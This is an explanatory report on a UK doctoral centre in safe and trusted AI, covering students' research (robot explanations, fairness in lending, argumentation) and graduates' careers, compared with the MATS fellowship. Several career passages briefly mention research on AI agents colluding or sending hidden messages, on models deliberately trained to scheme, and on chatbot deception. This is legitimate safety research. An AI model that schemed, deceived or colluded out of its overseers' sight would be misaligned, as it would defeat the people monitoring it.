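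Lennart Wachowiak studies how robots can explain their actions. For *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), he and his co-authors showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked whether and how the robot should then communicate. They registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick an analysis that suits the results.

The videos in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024) covered seven kinds of situation. Four videos showed successes, and two each showed errors, inabilities, poor choices, uncertainty, violated norms and unforeseen circumstances. Each participant saw the videos in a random order, so boredom did not always affect the same ones.

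Participants rated an explanation of why the robot had acted as it did among the two best responses in every situation except ordinary success. Apologies and requests for help were useful much less often. In STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), Wachowiak says people want an explanation when, for example, a robot violates a social norm or is uncertain how to carry out a request. A designer with time to build only one kind of response should probably choose explanations.

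The team also looked at whether personal factors, such as a person's general attitude to robots, predicted these preferences, and found no significant correlations. With 186 participants, a standard test has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so the study could easily have missed weaker ones.

People watching a video of a robot can easily ask for an explanation, because they aren't waiting for the robot to finish and the questionnaire has already given them the idea that it might explain itself. For *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), researchers in Massachusetts showed 372 people a robot that failed to hand over a cup. Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions, however much the robot's movements had already revealed. This may mean that people rarely turn down an explanation when offered one. Wachowiak's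 study partly addresses this problem, because his participants could prefer other responses and rated explanations lower when nothing had gone wrong.

A survey of this kind cannot show whether users' confidence is well placed, because they could be satisfied with a false explanation. For example, a robot whose sensor has failed could give a chair in its path as the reason for its action. One safeguard is to build the explanation from the information the robot used to choose its action.

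*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a way for robots whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and intentions to explain their actions. In the experiments, people wanted an explanation more when an action surprised them. They preferred short explanations that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances. The researchers then wrote one algorithm to identify surprising actions and another to find the relevant intention in the robot's program. A kitchen robot might explain that it put down a cup because it needed that hand to open the dishwasher. This supports King's 2019 argument that an explicit model makes a system easier to explain.

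For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people and sorted them into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A developer could use the collection to find questions that a robot can't answer. The STAI CDT reports that Wachowiak and Peter Tisnikar have also studied where people look when they are confused or something goes wrong while they work with an artificial agent. If gaze reliably indicates confusion, a robot could offer an explanation before anyone asks.

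### Farm work, warehouses and intimate health

Muhammad Malik interviewed people who pick fruit on British farms, many of them migrants or seasonal workers, for *Harvesting Perspectives* (2025), which he wrote with Brandão and Coopamootoo. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the researcher prepares topics but lets the conversation follow what the interviewee raises. The three then looked for themes that recurred across the interviews, concentrating on privacy, safety and inclusivity.

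*Muhammad Malik Explores Worker Perspectives on Agricultural Robots* (STAI CDT, 2025) reports that workers described hard and sometimes unsafe conditions, discrimination and harassment. They worried that robots would increase surveillance and weaken the camaraderie they valued at work. They also suggested robots that could help them by lifting heavy loads, spotting hazards, assisting in emergencies or getting managers to treat them more fairly.

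Some of these wishes may conflict. A camera that records a manager harassing a worker also records everyone else in the field, so a robot that makes managers accountable could increase the surveillance that workers fear. Interviews can reveal such a conflict before anyone builds the robot. Deciding who should control the recordings involves both design and power at work.

Other research suggests that the workers' worries are realistic. *Migrant Farmworkers' Experiences of Agricultural Technologies* (2024) reports, from a survey and interviews in Ontario, that tracking technology had already harmed workers' health and safety. Employers may see the machines differently. British growers surveyed for *Adoption of autonomous robots in the soft fruit sector* were generally optimistic about the prospects for robots. A developer who consulted only growers could easily miss the worries that pickers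 described to Malik.

Malik, Brandão and Coopamootoo also interviewed 12 warehouse workers for an article published in February 2026. Civic and Responsible AI's *AI and workers* lists some of the resulting proposals, including privacy controls for different zones, notices when surveillance is taking place and manual overrides.

Twelve interviews can reveal common concerns but are too few to measure how common they are. If the 12 were a random sample and everyone mentioned every concern they had, a concern shared by one worker in five would have a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of coming up at least once, compared with 46 per cent for a concern shared by one in twenty. If six of the 12 raised a concern, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all workers who have it would run from about 21 to 79 per cent. Interviewees are seldom a random sample, and someone who fears losing their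 job may not agree to talk.

Interviews about future robots also depend on what people can imagine. Brandão and other colleagues avoided this limitation in a study of restaurant robots in Japan by observing robots already at work and analysing customer reviews and news articles. Customers and managers mostly liked the robots. But the researchers found that the robots gave restaurants an incentive to employ too few staff, and that their technical failings made extra work for workers and customers. Malik plans to use simulations to test some of the workers' ideas, which may expose practical problems that nobody thought of in an interview.

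In 2026, the STAI CDT announced research on women's privacy concerns when they ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about sexual and reproductive health. A woman who asks about a missed period may reveal that she is pregnant, and where abortion is illegal, a record of the conversation could put her at risk. Asking women about their concerns can show what they fear and which questions they would rather not type, but finding out whether a company keeps or shares those questions requires examining its systems and contracts.

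### When a "fair" lending model does harm

Mackenzie Jorgensen investigated whether methods intended to make a model fairer help the disadvantaged group. *Not So Fair* (Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a bank that lends to applicants who a classifier predicts will repay. The researchers generated 100,000 artificial applicants, 12 per cent Black and 88 per cent White, from figures based on more than 300,000 credit scores from 2003. These figures give the distribution of scores in each racial group and the chance of repayment at each score. Only 34 per cent of the Black applicants would repay a loan. The classifier's only inputs were an applicant's race and credit score.

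A fairness constraint requires the classifier to make some statistic equal, or nearly equal, across the two groups. The researchers trained four standard types of classifier without a constraint and with each of five constraints. The results below are for one type, a decision tree, which was 88.2 per cent accurate without a constraint. The gaps are differences between the groups, in percentage points.

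| Constraint | What must be equal in both groups | Gap without constraint | Gap with constraint | Accuracy with constraint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved | 49.4 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Equality of opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay | 23.8 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| False positive rate parity | Share approved among those who would default | 20.4 | 0.3 | 87.4 |
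| Equalized odds | Both of the previous two | 23.8 | 3.8 | 85.4 |
| Error rate parity | Share of wrong predictions | 4.5 | 1.2 | 85.3 |

By these figures, the constraints worked, since every gap shrank and accuracy fell by less than four points. To estimate what happened to the applicants afterwards, Jorgensen and colleagues made one change to each borrower's credit score, adding 75 points if the borrower repaid and subtracting 150 if they defaulted. Rejected applicants kept their old scores. The researchers then calculated the average change in each group. The values of 75 and 150 came from earlier work by Lydia Liu and colleagues, who coined the term "delayed impact".

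The average score of Black applicants rose only with the unconstrained models and those with error rate parity. It generally fell with the other constraints, and demographic parity was the worst for every type of classifier. White applicants gained under all the constraints.

An invented example shows how a constraint can do this. Suppose there are 100 Black applicants, 34 of whom would repay a loan, and that repaying raises a person's score by 75 points while defaulting lowers it by 150. An unconstrained model approves 30 of them, of whom 24 repay and 6 default. Their scores change by a total of 24 × 75 − 6 × 150 = 900 points, an average gain of 9 across the whole group. To match the approval rate of White applicants, the bank approves 60 instead, of whom 32 repay and 28 default. That is 8 more repayments but 22 more defaults, and the total change becomes 32 × 75 − 28 × 150 = −1,800 points,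 an average loss of 18.

Much of the harm follows from the two numbers the researchers chose. If an applicant has a probability p of repaying, the expected change in their score after receiving a loan is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A classifier trained for accuracy approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay, so it already makes some loans that lower the borrower's expected score. A constraint that extends lending to even riskier applicants can only make the average worse.

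Jorgensen and colleagues tested how much their result depended on these numbers by drawing the score changes at random around three different pairs of averages. In one version, a repayment added 100 points on average and a default subtracted 100. The break-even probability of repayment is then one-half, which is also the cut-off for the most accurate classifier. Maximising accuracy therefore also maximises the group's average score, so the constraints were almost certain to look worse.

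The version that added 150 points for a repayment and subtracted 75 for a default is more informative. Here a loan helps anyone with more than a one in three chance of repaying, so some additional lending should do good. The results differed less between constraints in this version, but demographic parity still produced the lowest result for Black applicants, which suggests that it led to many loans to people who were very unlikely to repay.

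Error rate parity probably did little harm because the unconstrained model's error rates were already similar across groups, so meeting the constraint required little change in lending to Black applicants. The other constraints changed loans to Black applicants much more than loans to White applicants, probably because the training method balances fairness against overall accuracy. Black applicants are only 12 per cent of the data, so poor decisions about them reduce overall accuracy less than equally poor decisions about White applicants.

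The researchers' other experiments fit this explanation. They generated eight more datasets, varying the proportion of Black applicants and the proportion of them who would repay. When Black applicants were 88 per cent of the training data, the constrained models were no longer much worse for them than the unconstrained one. Four of the constraints did less harm when Black applicants were better represented, but even then the models using them at best matched the unconstrained one. Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the data had little effect, which is true only of the unconstrained model and of error rate parity.

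The change in Black applicants' scores was statistically significant for those four constraints. Significance means less in a simulation than in a survey, because a researcher can make even a tiny difference significant by generating enough artificial applicants. The size of the effect and whether the assumptions behind it are realistic matter more.

Some of the simulation's assumptions are restrictive. The applicants have no income, savings or debts, and the simulation stops after one change in their scores, so it does not follow someone whose default leads to a refusal the next year. It also leaves out effects that do not appear in a credit score, such as when a borrower can take a job because the loan paid for a car, or when a rejected applicant turns to a more expensive lender and is harmed.

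The study refutes the assumption that a model which satisfies a fairness constraint is always better for the disadvantaged group. It does not show that lenders should abandon such constraints, and it does not apply directly to decisions in which a wrong approval does the person little harm. An unsuitable candidate invited to a job interview, for example, may lose an afternoon. Jorgensen and colleagues recommend estimating the effects on people before choosing a constraint, which seems right. But someone has to decide how many repaid loans make up for one default, and a bank and a borrower may disagree.

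### Simulated social media

Anna Gausen used an agent-based model to study how social media platforms choose what their users see. In such a model, a programmer creates many artificial users, gives each one rules for reading and sharing posts, and observes how the whole population behaves. The researcher can then change the algorithm that selects the posts and run the model again with the same population. Real platforms rarely let outsiders do this. STAI CDT reports that Gausen presented work on fake news and agent-based modelling at a workshop in 2021, and that the *Journal of Data and Information Quality* later published her paper on the effects of algorithmic curation.

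Small changes in the rules can have large effects. Suppose that everyone who shares a post has ten followers, and each follower has an 8 per cent chance of sharing it. Each sharer then leads to 0.8 more on average, and the post is shared by an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 people. If a new algorithm raises the chance to 9 per cent, that number doubles to 10. At 11 per cent, each sharer leads to more than one other on average, and the post can keep spreading until it runs out of new readers.

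A model like this can show how an algorithm could spread false stories even if nobody designed it to. But an error of one percentage point in the assumed sharing rate would affect the results here as much as the change of algorithm. To predict what would happen on a real platform, researchers need to base the model's rules on data about real users and then check its results against other data. A model that matches past behaviour may still fail after the algorithm changes, because people may respond by using the platform differently.

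### Computational argumentation

Jorgensen's and Gausen's simulations estimate effects on whole groups, but a person refused a loan wants to know whether the refusal was justified. Computational argumentation, a branch of symbolic AI, can help with such disputes. It represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and calculates which to accept. A program accepts an argument if it has rejected every argument that attacks it, and rejects an argument if it has accepted any that attacks it.

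For example, if argument A attacks argument B and B attacks argument C, the program accepts A because nothing attacks it, and therefore rejects B. It then accepts C, because B was the only objection to C. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, these rules do not determine which to accept. A cautious program would accept neither, while a more permissive one could accept either but not both.

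Madeleine Waller has used argumentation to detect bias in automated decisions. To illustrate this with the same three-argument pattern, suppose a model refuses a woman a loan and she suspects that her postcode was the reason.

- C: The model refused her because of her postcode.
- B: No, it refused her because of her low income.
- A: It approved other applicants whose incomes were just as low.

A defeats B, so C stands. If most people in that postcode belong to one ethnic group, the bank has reason to investigate discrimination. An investigator can also see which comparison led to the conclusion, whereas a gap in approval rates does not show why any one person was refused.

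The program accepts C only because nobody has raised a better objection. If someone adds that her debts were much larger than those of the approved applicants, this argument attacks C, and the program rejects C. Both results follow correctly from the arguments entered at the time, but the program cannot find a missing argument or check whether the income figures are accurate.

Waller also presented a paper in 2023 on whether methods for reducing bias are practical and legal. This is directly relevant to Jorgensen's experiments because the classifiers take race as one of their two inputs, and many lenders could not lawfully use race in this way, even to help a disadvantaged group.

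Other students study the arguments themselves. Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli has worked on classifying the patterns of argument that people use in ethical reasoning. Gabriel Freedman applied argument mining, which extracts arguments from ordinary text, to detecting scientific fraud. Both kinds of work could help with real disputes, which are seldom set out as a list of arguments and attacks.

Fabrizio Russo's contestable neural networks extend the idea of dispute to the causal relationships in a model. His paper on them, presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023, covers causal discovery, which is working out from data which variables influence which others, and knowledge injection, which is building what people know into the network. The two complement each other if a person can inspect the causal relationships, object to one that is wrong and have the network take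 the correction into account.

For example, the data might suggest that an applicant's postcode affects whether they repay a loan. A credit expert could object that postcodes only reflect differences in income and delete that arrow from the diagram. A network that has to conform to the corrected diagram can no longer use the postcode directly. This gives people more control than an explanation alone, which might show the applicant that her postcode counted against her but give no one a way to change that.

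The correction is only as good as the expert's knowledge. People in that postcode may default more often than others with the same income, perhaps because the main local employer has just closed. Deleting the arrow would then make the predictions less accurate, though the bank might still have good reasons to delete it. To test how well people make these corrections, an experiment could give them diagrams with a few wrong arrows and count how many they correct and how many good ones they remove.

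## What is known of the graduates' careers

At least 11 of the about 32 students in the centre's first three cohorts have gone on to jobs in research or research funding. Information about these 11 comes from the centre's news items and the websites of employers and funders. The centre does not appear to have published figures on what the others did.

### Safe Intelligence

Patrick Henriksen, the centre's first graduate, had passed his doctoral examination by December 2023. According to STAI CDT (2023), he was already working full-time at Safe Intelligence, a company spun out of Imperial, where he expected to continue developing methods for robust machine learning.

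Alessio Lomuscio, Henriksen's supervisor, started the company in 2021 and is its chief technology officer, and Steven Willmott is its chief executive. Silverman, in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, describes the company's product as software that checks a model under a whole range of conditions at once. For example, it could check an aircraft's landing system against every change of light that a sunset might bring, while ordinary testing would try particular sunsets. The software can also make a model more robust, and its intended uses include lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft.

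The company raised £4.15 million in 2025 from investors led by Amadeus Capital Partners. It was then still offering the software through an early user programme, so the investment shows that investors expect a market for verification, but not that customers are paying for it on any scale.

According to a profile by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, the company's tools cover neural networks and decision trees that work with images or tables of data. One method, H²V, assesses whether an image classifier is robust to rotating, enlarging or shifting the picture. A few numbers, such as an angle and a scale, describe all of these changes. H²V reduces these numbers to positions along a single winding line, and relies on a limit to how fast the network's output can change along it.

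Suppose rotation is the only change, the correct class leads by 0.4 at every angle the program checks, and the lead can change by at most 0.1 per degree. The lead cannot disappear within 4 degrees of a checked angle, so checks slightly less than 8 degrees apart cover every rotation. But if the lead can actually change by 0.2 per degree, the network could be wrong halfway between two checks. According to AI Engineer, the method is provably sound only under specified conditions, and a correct limit on how fast the lead can change is presumably one of them.

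The company says it has validated image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, more than twice as many as the largest network in the 2025 verification competition. The advance is smaller than this comparison suggests if the check varied only a few numbers, as H²V does.

Although Safe Intelligence was founded on proofs, in 2026 it introduced Spec27, which tests applications built on language models. Customers specify how an application should behave, and Spec27 generates tests from the specification and runs them through the interface that users have. Willmott, in *Spec27*, says thorough coverage is particularly hard for these applications because the models and the range of inputs are huge, and because customers often have no access to the model. Faster verifiers would not solve the access problem, because a verifier needs the network's parameters, and a bank that builds a chatbot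 on another company's model doesn't have them.

Benedikt Brückner probably works at Safe Intelligence too. At the centre's retreat in July 2026, he spoke about doing research at a start-up, where clients' needs shape the questions. STAI CDT (2026) does not name the start-up, but an unofficial copy of Safe Intelligence's team page, *Making AI safe and secure*, lists him as a research scientist. It also lists Atri Sharma, who worked with Lomuscio on robust XGBoost models and was still a PhD student at the centre in 2025.

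Henriksen is not on that page. He may have left, or the copy may be out of date or incomplete. An online bibliography, *Patrick Henriksen*, lists a February 2025 paper of his on neural network verification, so he was still publishing in the field more than a year after his doctorate.

If the team page is right, Lomuscio's company has hired three of the students who worked with him. This is good for them but is weak evidence of wider demand for people who can verify neural networks, because Lomuscio already knew their work.

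### Universities and research institutes

Mackenzie Jorgensen's first job was close to her doctoral research on fairness. When STAI CDT (2025) interviewed her that July, she was a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, working on ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI. The project covers how people oversee AI systems already in use and whether the law permits interventions based on a system's uncertainty. These might include hiding a recommendation from a caseworker when the model's confidence in it is low.

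Avinash Kori, whose thesis was about getting AI to perceive a scene as separate objects, stayed at Imperial as a postdoctoral researcher. In STAI CDT's *Avinash Kori on his research, PhD highlights and what’s next* (2025), he said that a prize fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council would support him for 12 months, and that he would then apply for faculty posts or further fellowships. The fellowship ended in about August 2026, so he may have moved since.

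Richard Willis took a postdoctoral post in June 2025 on a project led by Yali Du, one of the centre's supervisors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funds the project. STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025) explains that the project tests how AI assistants behave when their user's interests conflict with other people's. For example, an assistant asked to book a doctor's appointment could take the earliest one or leave it for someone who may be more seriously ill. Willis worries that competition will push developers towards assistants that always put their user first. He plans to produce tests that developers can run on their models.

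The project was one of 20 funded in that round. The AI Security Institute also funded teams at Oxford, Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, so the award is a reasonable sign that reviewers outside the centre valued Du's proposal, though they were not assessing Willis's doctorate.

Willis valued the intellectual freedom and friendships of his PhD, but said his research had leaned towards theory and sometimes felt removed from practical use. He also said that his work so far had been individual, although the centre exists partly to train students together.

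Three other speakers at the 2026 retreat described research after the PhD. Madeleine Waller discussed postdoctoral work as a way to explore different fields, and Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli spoke about a postdoctoral position abroad. Alex Jackson had obtained funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, and used it to carry out a project. STAI CDT did not say who employed any of the three.

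Postdoctoral posts are usually temporary, and public grants or charities often pay for them. Getting these posts shows that the graduates could compete for research jobs, but it is too early to tell how many will have lasting research careers.

### Alignment organisations

Francis Rhys Ward is research director of Arrow, a new AI safety non-profit in London. His profile from MATS, an alignment fellowship where he is a mentor, lists six earlier employers, including the AI safety non-profits Redwood Research and LawZero, the UK AI Security Institute, and GovAI, which studies AI policy. The profile does not date these jobs, so some may have come before or during his PhD.

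Ward's doctoral research defined intention and deception mathematically. He now expects the people he mentors to take on fairly simple empirical projects by default. His suggestions include training a "model organism" (a model that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as scheming, so they can study it) and compiling public information on how AI companies monitor their systems.

Ward's co-author Matt MacDermott was also a research scientist at LawZero. He joined the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in January 2026 as an associate program officer for technical AI safety, according to its *Matt MacDermott*. He can influence which alignment research gets funded, and his attempts to define goal-directedness should help him judge proposals that depend on such ideas.

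Nandi Schoots is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oxford on a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's profile, *Nandi Schoots*, lists her in its class of 2024 and lists preventing AI agents from colluding or sending each other hidden messages among her interests. In 2021, as a student at the centre, she presented a paper on the safety of inductive logic programming, a symbolic method that learns logical rules from examples. She now studies how to control neural networks before and during training.

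The centre does not deserve all the credit for these careers, because all three graduates probably arrived with an interest in AI safety. Ward began working on the risks of artificial general intelligence in 2019, the year before he joined. According to her MATS page, Schoots was a main organiser of the first AI Safety Camp in 2018, before the centre had any students. MacDermott already described an interest in alignment in his student profile. The centre gave them several years of funding to pursue these interests. Without it, they might have found another way into the field, though perhaps with less time to work on difficult definitions.

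### The 11 careers

The table gives thesis titles in italics. Where only a student's topic is known, it appears in ordinary type, and the final thesis may have been about something else.

| Name | Cohort | Thesis or topic | First known post after the PhD | Latest known post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Henriksen | 2019 | *Robust Neural Networks: Verification, Training, and Repair* | Safe Intelligence, 2023 | Same | STAI CDT |
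| Alex Jackson | 2019 | Aligning AI with human values | ARIA-funded research project | Same | STAI CDT |
| Nandi Schoots | 2019 | Psychology-inspired AI | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford | Same | Future of Life Institute |
| Mackenzie Jorgensen | 2020 | *Mitigating Negative Impacts from Socio-Technical AI* | Researcher, Alan Turing Institute, 2025 | Same | STAI CDT |
| Francis Rhys Ward | 2020 | AI deception | Unclear, as his earlier jobs are undated | Research director, Arrow | MATS |
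| Richard Willis | Probably 2020 | Unknown | Postdoctoral researcher under Yali Du, 2025 | Same | STAI CDT |
| Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli | 2021 | Arguments in ethical debates | Postdoctoral researcher abroad | Same | STAI CDT |
| Benedikt Brückner | 2021 | Neural network verification | Start-up, probably Safe Intelligence | Same | STAI CDT |
| Avinash Kori | 2021 | *Towards Human like Visual Reasoning: Theory and Applications of Object-centric Learning* | Postdoctoral researcher, Imperial, 2025 | Same | STAI CDT |
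| Matt MacDermott | 2021 | Safe reinforcement learning | Research scientist, LawZero | Associate program officer, Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Madeleine Waller | 2021 | Detecting bias in data | Postdoctoral researcher | Same | STAI CDT |

Willis's cohort is inferred. The centre does not list him among its 2019 or 2021 students, and if he had started in 2022, he would have had to finish in under three years.

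In their latest known posts, six of the 11 graduates work at universities or research institutes: Jorgensen, Kori, Willis, Schoots, Bezou-Vrakatseli and Waller. Henriksen and Brückner went to companies, probably Safe Intelligence in both cases. Ward and MacDermott work for organisations that carry out or fund alignment research. Jackson's employer is unclear.

None of the 11 is known to work for a large AI laboratory, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or for a government or policy organisation. Ward has previously worked for both a government organisation and a policy organisation, and a government grant funds Willis's project.

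### Ways into work during the PhD

Before she graduated, Jorgensen spent six months as an intern at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body (STAI CDT, *Mackenzie Jorgensen on her internship at the Centre for Data Ethics*, 2023). King's College London's *Mackenzie Jorgensen* dates the internship to 2022. She worked on a review of bias in algorithms and on the responsible use of demographic data. A lack of such data makes fairness research difficult in practice, since a bank that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity cannot easily check whether it treats ethnic groups equally. Her later post at the Turing Institute also combined technical and legal questions, so the internship was probably useful preparation.

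The Turing Institute's Enrichment Scheme hosted Waller and Anna Gausen in 2023/24, and Bezou-Vrakatseli, Andrei-Bogdan Balcau and Chiara Di Bonaventura the following year. Gausen co-wrote a report on the security risks of generative AI for a policy research centre at the institute. Waller and Bezou-Vrakatseli both became postdoctoral researchers. The scheme is competitive and probably selects people who already want a research career, so it may not be the reason they got these posts.

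Two other students took fellowships outside computer science. Hana Kopecka held a digital humanism fellowship at the Institute for Human Sciences, which specialises in the humanities and social sciences. In spring 2025, Israel Mason-Williams, an affiliated student, held a Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy (STAI CDT).

At the 2026 retreat, members of a formal methods team at the chip designer Arm described their work and explained how to apply for jobs in industry. Chip designers have used formal verification for decades, because mistakes in finished chips are expensive and often can't be fixed by software updates. Arm could therefore be a good fit for students trained in symbolic methods, although none of the 11 graduates is known to work there. Arm is also a partner in Lorna Jarrett's studentship on career planning in the semiconductor industry (King's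 College London's *Lorna Jarrett*).

The retreat also included advice on writing a CV and a discussion of academic careers with Elizabeth Black, the current director, and Michael Luck, the founding director. The centre employs a senior external engagement manager, Amir Kayani, to connect students with outside organisations (STAI CDT).

### The graduates who are missing

The figure of 32 students comes from 11 profiles for 2019 (STAI CDT), 11 people welcomed in 2020 and ten profiles for 2021 (STAI CDT). Four-year funding for full-time students in all three cohorts had ended by autumn 2025. Some of the remaining 21 may not have graduated, as they may have studied part-time, taken a break or needed longer to write up.

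They include Dylan Cope, Henrik Åslund and Aamal Hussain from the first cohort, Gausen and Fabrizio Russo from the second, and Luke Thorburn and Lennart Wachowiak from the third. The centre's news has covered these students' papers, talks and workshops, but not their careers after the PhD. Several may have good jobs that they or their employers describe elsewhere.

Two of the 32 are known to have gone to companies. If Jackson and the other 21 did too, the total would be 24, so the share who went to companies could be anywhere from 6 to 75 per cent.

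The 11 known careers are also unlikely to be typical. Eight come from the centre's interviews and alumni panel, and a centre that wants to encourage its students has good reason to invite people who are doing well. People who left without a degree, are looking for work or have taken a job unrelated to AI are less likely to be invited and may be less keen to accept.

Uneven news coverage can greatly distort the picture. Suppose that 16 of the 32 graduates went into research and 16 did something else, and that news items covered ten of the researchers but only one of the others. Researchers would then be ten of the 11 graduates covered, or 91 per cent, when their true share was half.

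Information on the other three careers, those of Ward, MacDermott and Schoots, comes from alignment organisations and funders, which often post biographies of their staff and fellows. Banks and large software companies rarely do this for ordinary engineers. The known careers may therefore overrepresent graduates who work on alignment, as well as those who are successful.

### Edinburgh's published destinations

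The University of Edinburgh's doctoral centre in biomedical AI recruited students from 2019 to 2023, the same years as the King's centre. As of autumn 2025, 42 per cent of the Edinburgh graduates were in industry, 42 per cent in academia, 11 per cent in research organisations and 5 per cent in healthcare, according to AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations*. Employers included AstraZeneca, Novartis, Genomics England and several universities.

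The page doesn't give the number of graduates these percentages cover. The smallest number that produces all four is 19, with eight in industry, eight in academia, two in research organisations and one in healthcare. If there were 19, each graduate would account for about five percentage points, and a couple of job changes would noticeably alter the chart.

Edinburgh's figures show that a centre of similar age can publish such a breakdown, but they are not a benchmark for King's and Imperial, because drug companies recruit specialists in biomedical AI and may have little use for someone who studies argumentation. Biomedical AI CDT's *Alumni* also names 13 graduates from the first two cohorts, with their thesis titles, supervisors and degree dates, which run from August 2024 to August 2025. An outsider can use this list to look up what they did next. The page also lists placements for 20 students,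 at organisations including Microsoft, AstraZeneca and the AI company Anthropic. According to the page, some of these placements led to jobs.

Categories like Edinburgh's can be hard to apply. One graduate, Filippo Corponi, returned to work as a psychiatrist in the National Health Service and then took up a research fellowship at Imperial, so he could count under healthcare or academia. Jorgensen would be similarly hard to classify, since the Turing Institute could count as academia or a research organisation. The Edinburgh pages also omit the number of students who left without a doctorate, which an applicant might find as useful as the names of employers.

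## How the training differs from alignment fellowships

MATS, where Francis Rhys Ward is now a mentor, prepares people for alignment research in months instead of years. Its first full-scale programme, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Dane Sherburn*. By January 2026, it had supported more than 500 researchers (MATS, 2026), and that autumn it moved to three cohorts a year.

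A MATS fellow usually agrees on a project with a mentor in the early weeks, writes a research plan and presents a poster at the end. A research manager checks in regularly and helps with stalled projects, job applications and conference papers. About three-quarters of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months, for a total of 9 to 15 months. To continue, they need their mentor's endorsement and a good result in a double-blind review of their work.

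Israel Mason-Williams, one of the centre's affiliated students, took a different kind of fellowship in 2026, a five-month programme on evaluating AI systems. *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026) describes the programme. The table compares the centre's funded studentships with this programme and with the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027.

| | The centre | MATS | AI evaluation programme |
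|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | Five months |
| Selection | Normally a first-class degree, and a research proposal | General application, tests for some tracks, then ranking by mentors | 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants |
| Mentors | Academics at King's and Imperial | Researchers at AI companies, non-profits and elsewhere | Speakers from industry, universities and government |
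| Funder | UKRI, with contributions from industry | Philanthropic donors | Coefficient Giving |
| Methods taught | Mainly symbolic AI, with responsible research | Whatever the mentor's project requires | Statistics, psychometrics, AI and human-computer interaction |
| Output | Thesis | Research project and poster, often a paper | Research presentation |
| Qualification | PhD | No degree | None that Mason-Williams mentions |
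| Alumni outcomes | 11 known careers among about 32 students, mostly in research | 75 per cent of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | Too recent to know |

MATS fellows have much more to spend on computing than the centre's students had. For the winter cohort, MATS (2026) offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks, while the centre gave each student at least £2,500 a year to cover both research costs and conferences. Students could also use their universities' equipment. That is enough for proofs or interviews, but training many versions of a large language model would probably require other funding. MATS also pays fellows $6,400 a month and provides housing and meals, while the centre's expected stipend for 2024 was about £1,770 a month.

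Applicants to MATS start with short written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Candidates for its empirical track may later take a coding assessment that lasts three to five hours. MATS says many of its successful fellows come from fields such as mathematics, physics and policy research.

An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, which reads like an internal document, gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, or about one offer for every 18 applicants. It also describes a formula for the empirical track that multiplies an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience is directly relevant and by 0.6 if it is distant. A logician with a research score of 90 and distant experience would get 54, less than someone with a score of 60 and directly relevant experience. If the analysis is accurate, people from other fields are invited to apply but are at a disadvantage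 on this track.

The 75 per cent in the table is MATS's own figure for alumni working in AI alignment, transparency and security. In January, MATS gave a figure of about 80 per cent for AI safety and security. The newer figure includes more recent alumni, some of whom may still be studying or looking for work. It is a much higher share than anyone could establish for the centre's graduates, but it doesn't show how much MATS contributed, because MATS selects people who already want to do this work. Other fellowships publish even less. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names the employers of 27 of more than 200 fellows.

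The unsigned analysis also covers a survey that 123 MATS alumni chose to answer in 2025. Of these, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with getting them a reference from their mentor. Alumni who volunteer to answer have probably done better than average, but their answers still suggest that MATS acts partly as a credential, as a PhD does.

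### Depth and speed

Besides making proofs possible, an explicit model gives people a language for discussing a system, according to STAI CDT (2023). A nurse can read a robot's rule that privacy outranks speed and object to it before the robot enters the ward, but nobody can object in the same way to one of the millions of numbers in a neural network.

A PhD also gives a student more time to find and correct mistakes. Ward's definitions of deception and intention appeared three and four years after he joined the centre. Interviews can take just as long, since the researcher first has to find farm workers willing to talk about their employers. A fellow who finds a flaw in a definition in week 10 of 12 has little time to fix it before the poster session.

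However, the most capable AI systems are neural networks, and many of their risks still lack a specification. A fellow can study deception before anyone has a definition that works for chatbots, by giving a chatbot opportunities to deceive and recording what it does. An experiment like that can fit into 12 weeks, and its results may help someone else write the definition.

Short programmes can also respond faster. A student who started at the centre in October 2022 chose a topic the month before ChatGPT appeared and reached the end of a four-year studentship in autumn 2026. Several students at the centre have moved towards language models, but their supervisors and early training still shape what they do. MATS recruits new mentors and fellows for each cohort. When applications opened for its autumn 2026 programme, MATS announced new tracks on biosecurity and on founding organisations.

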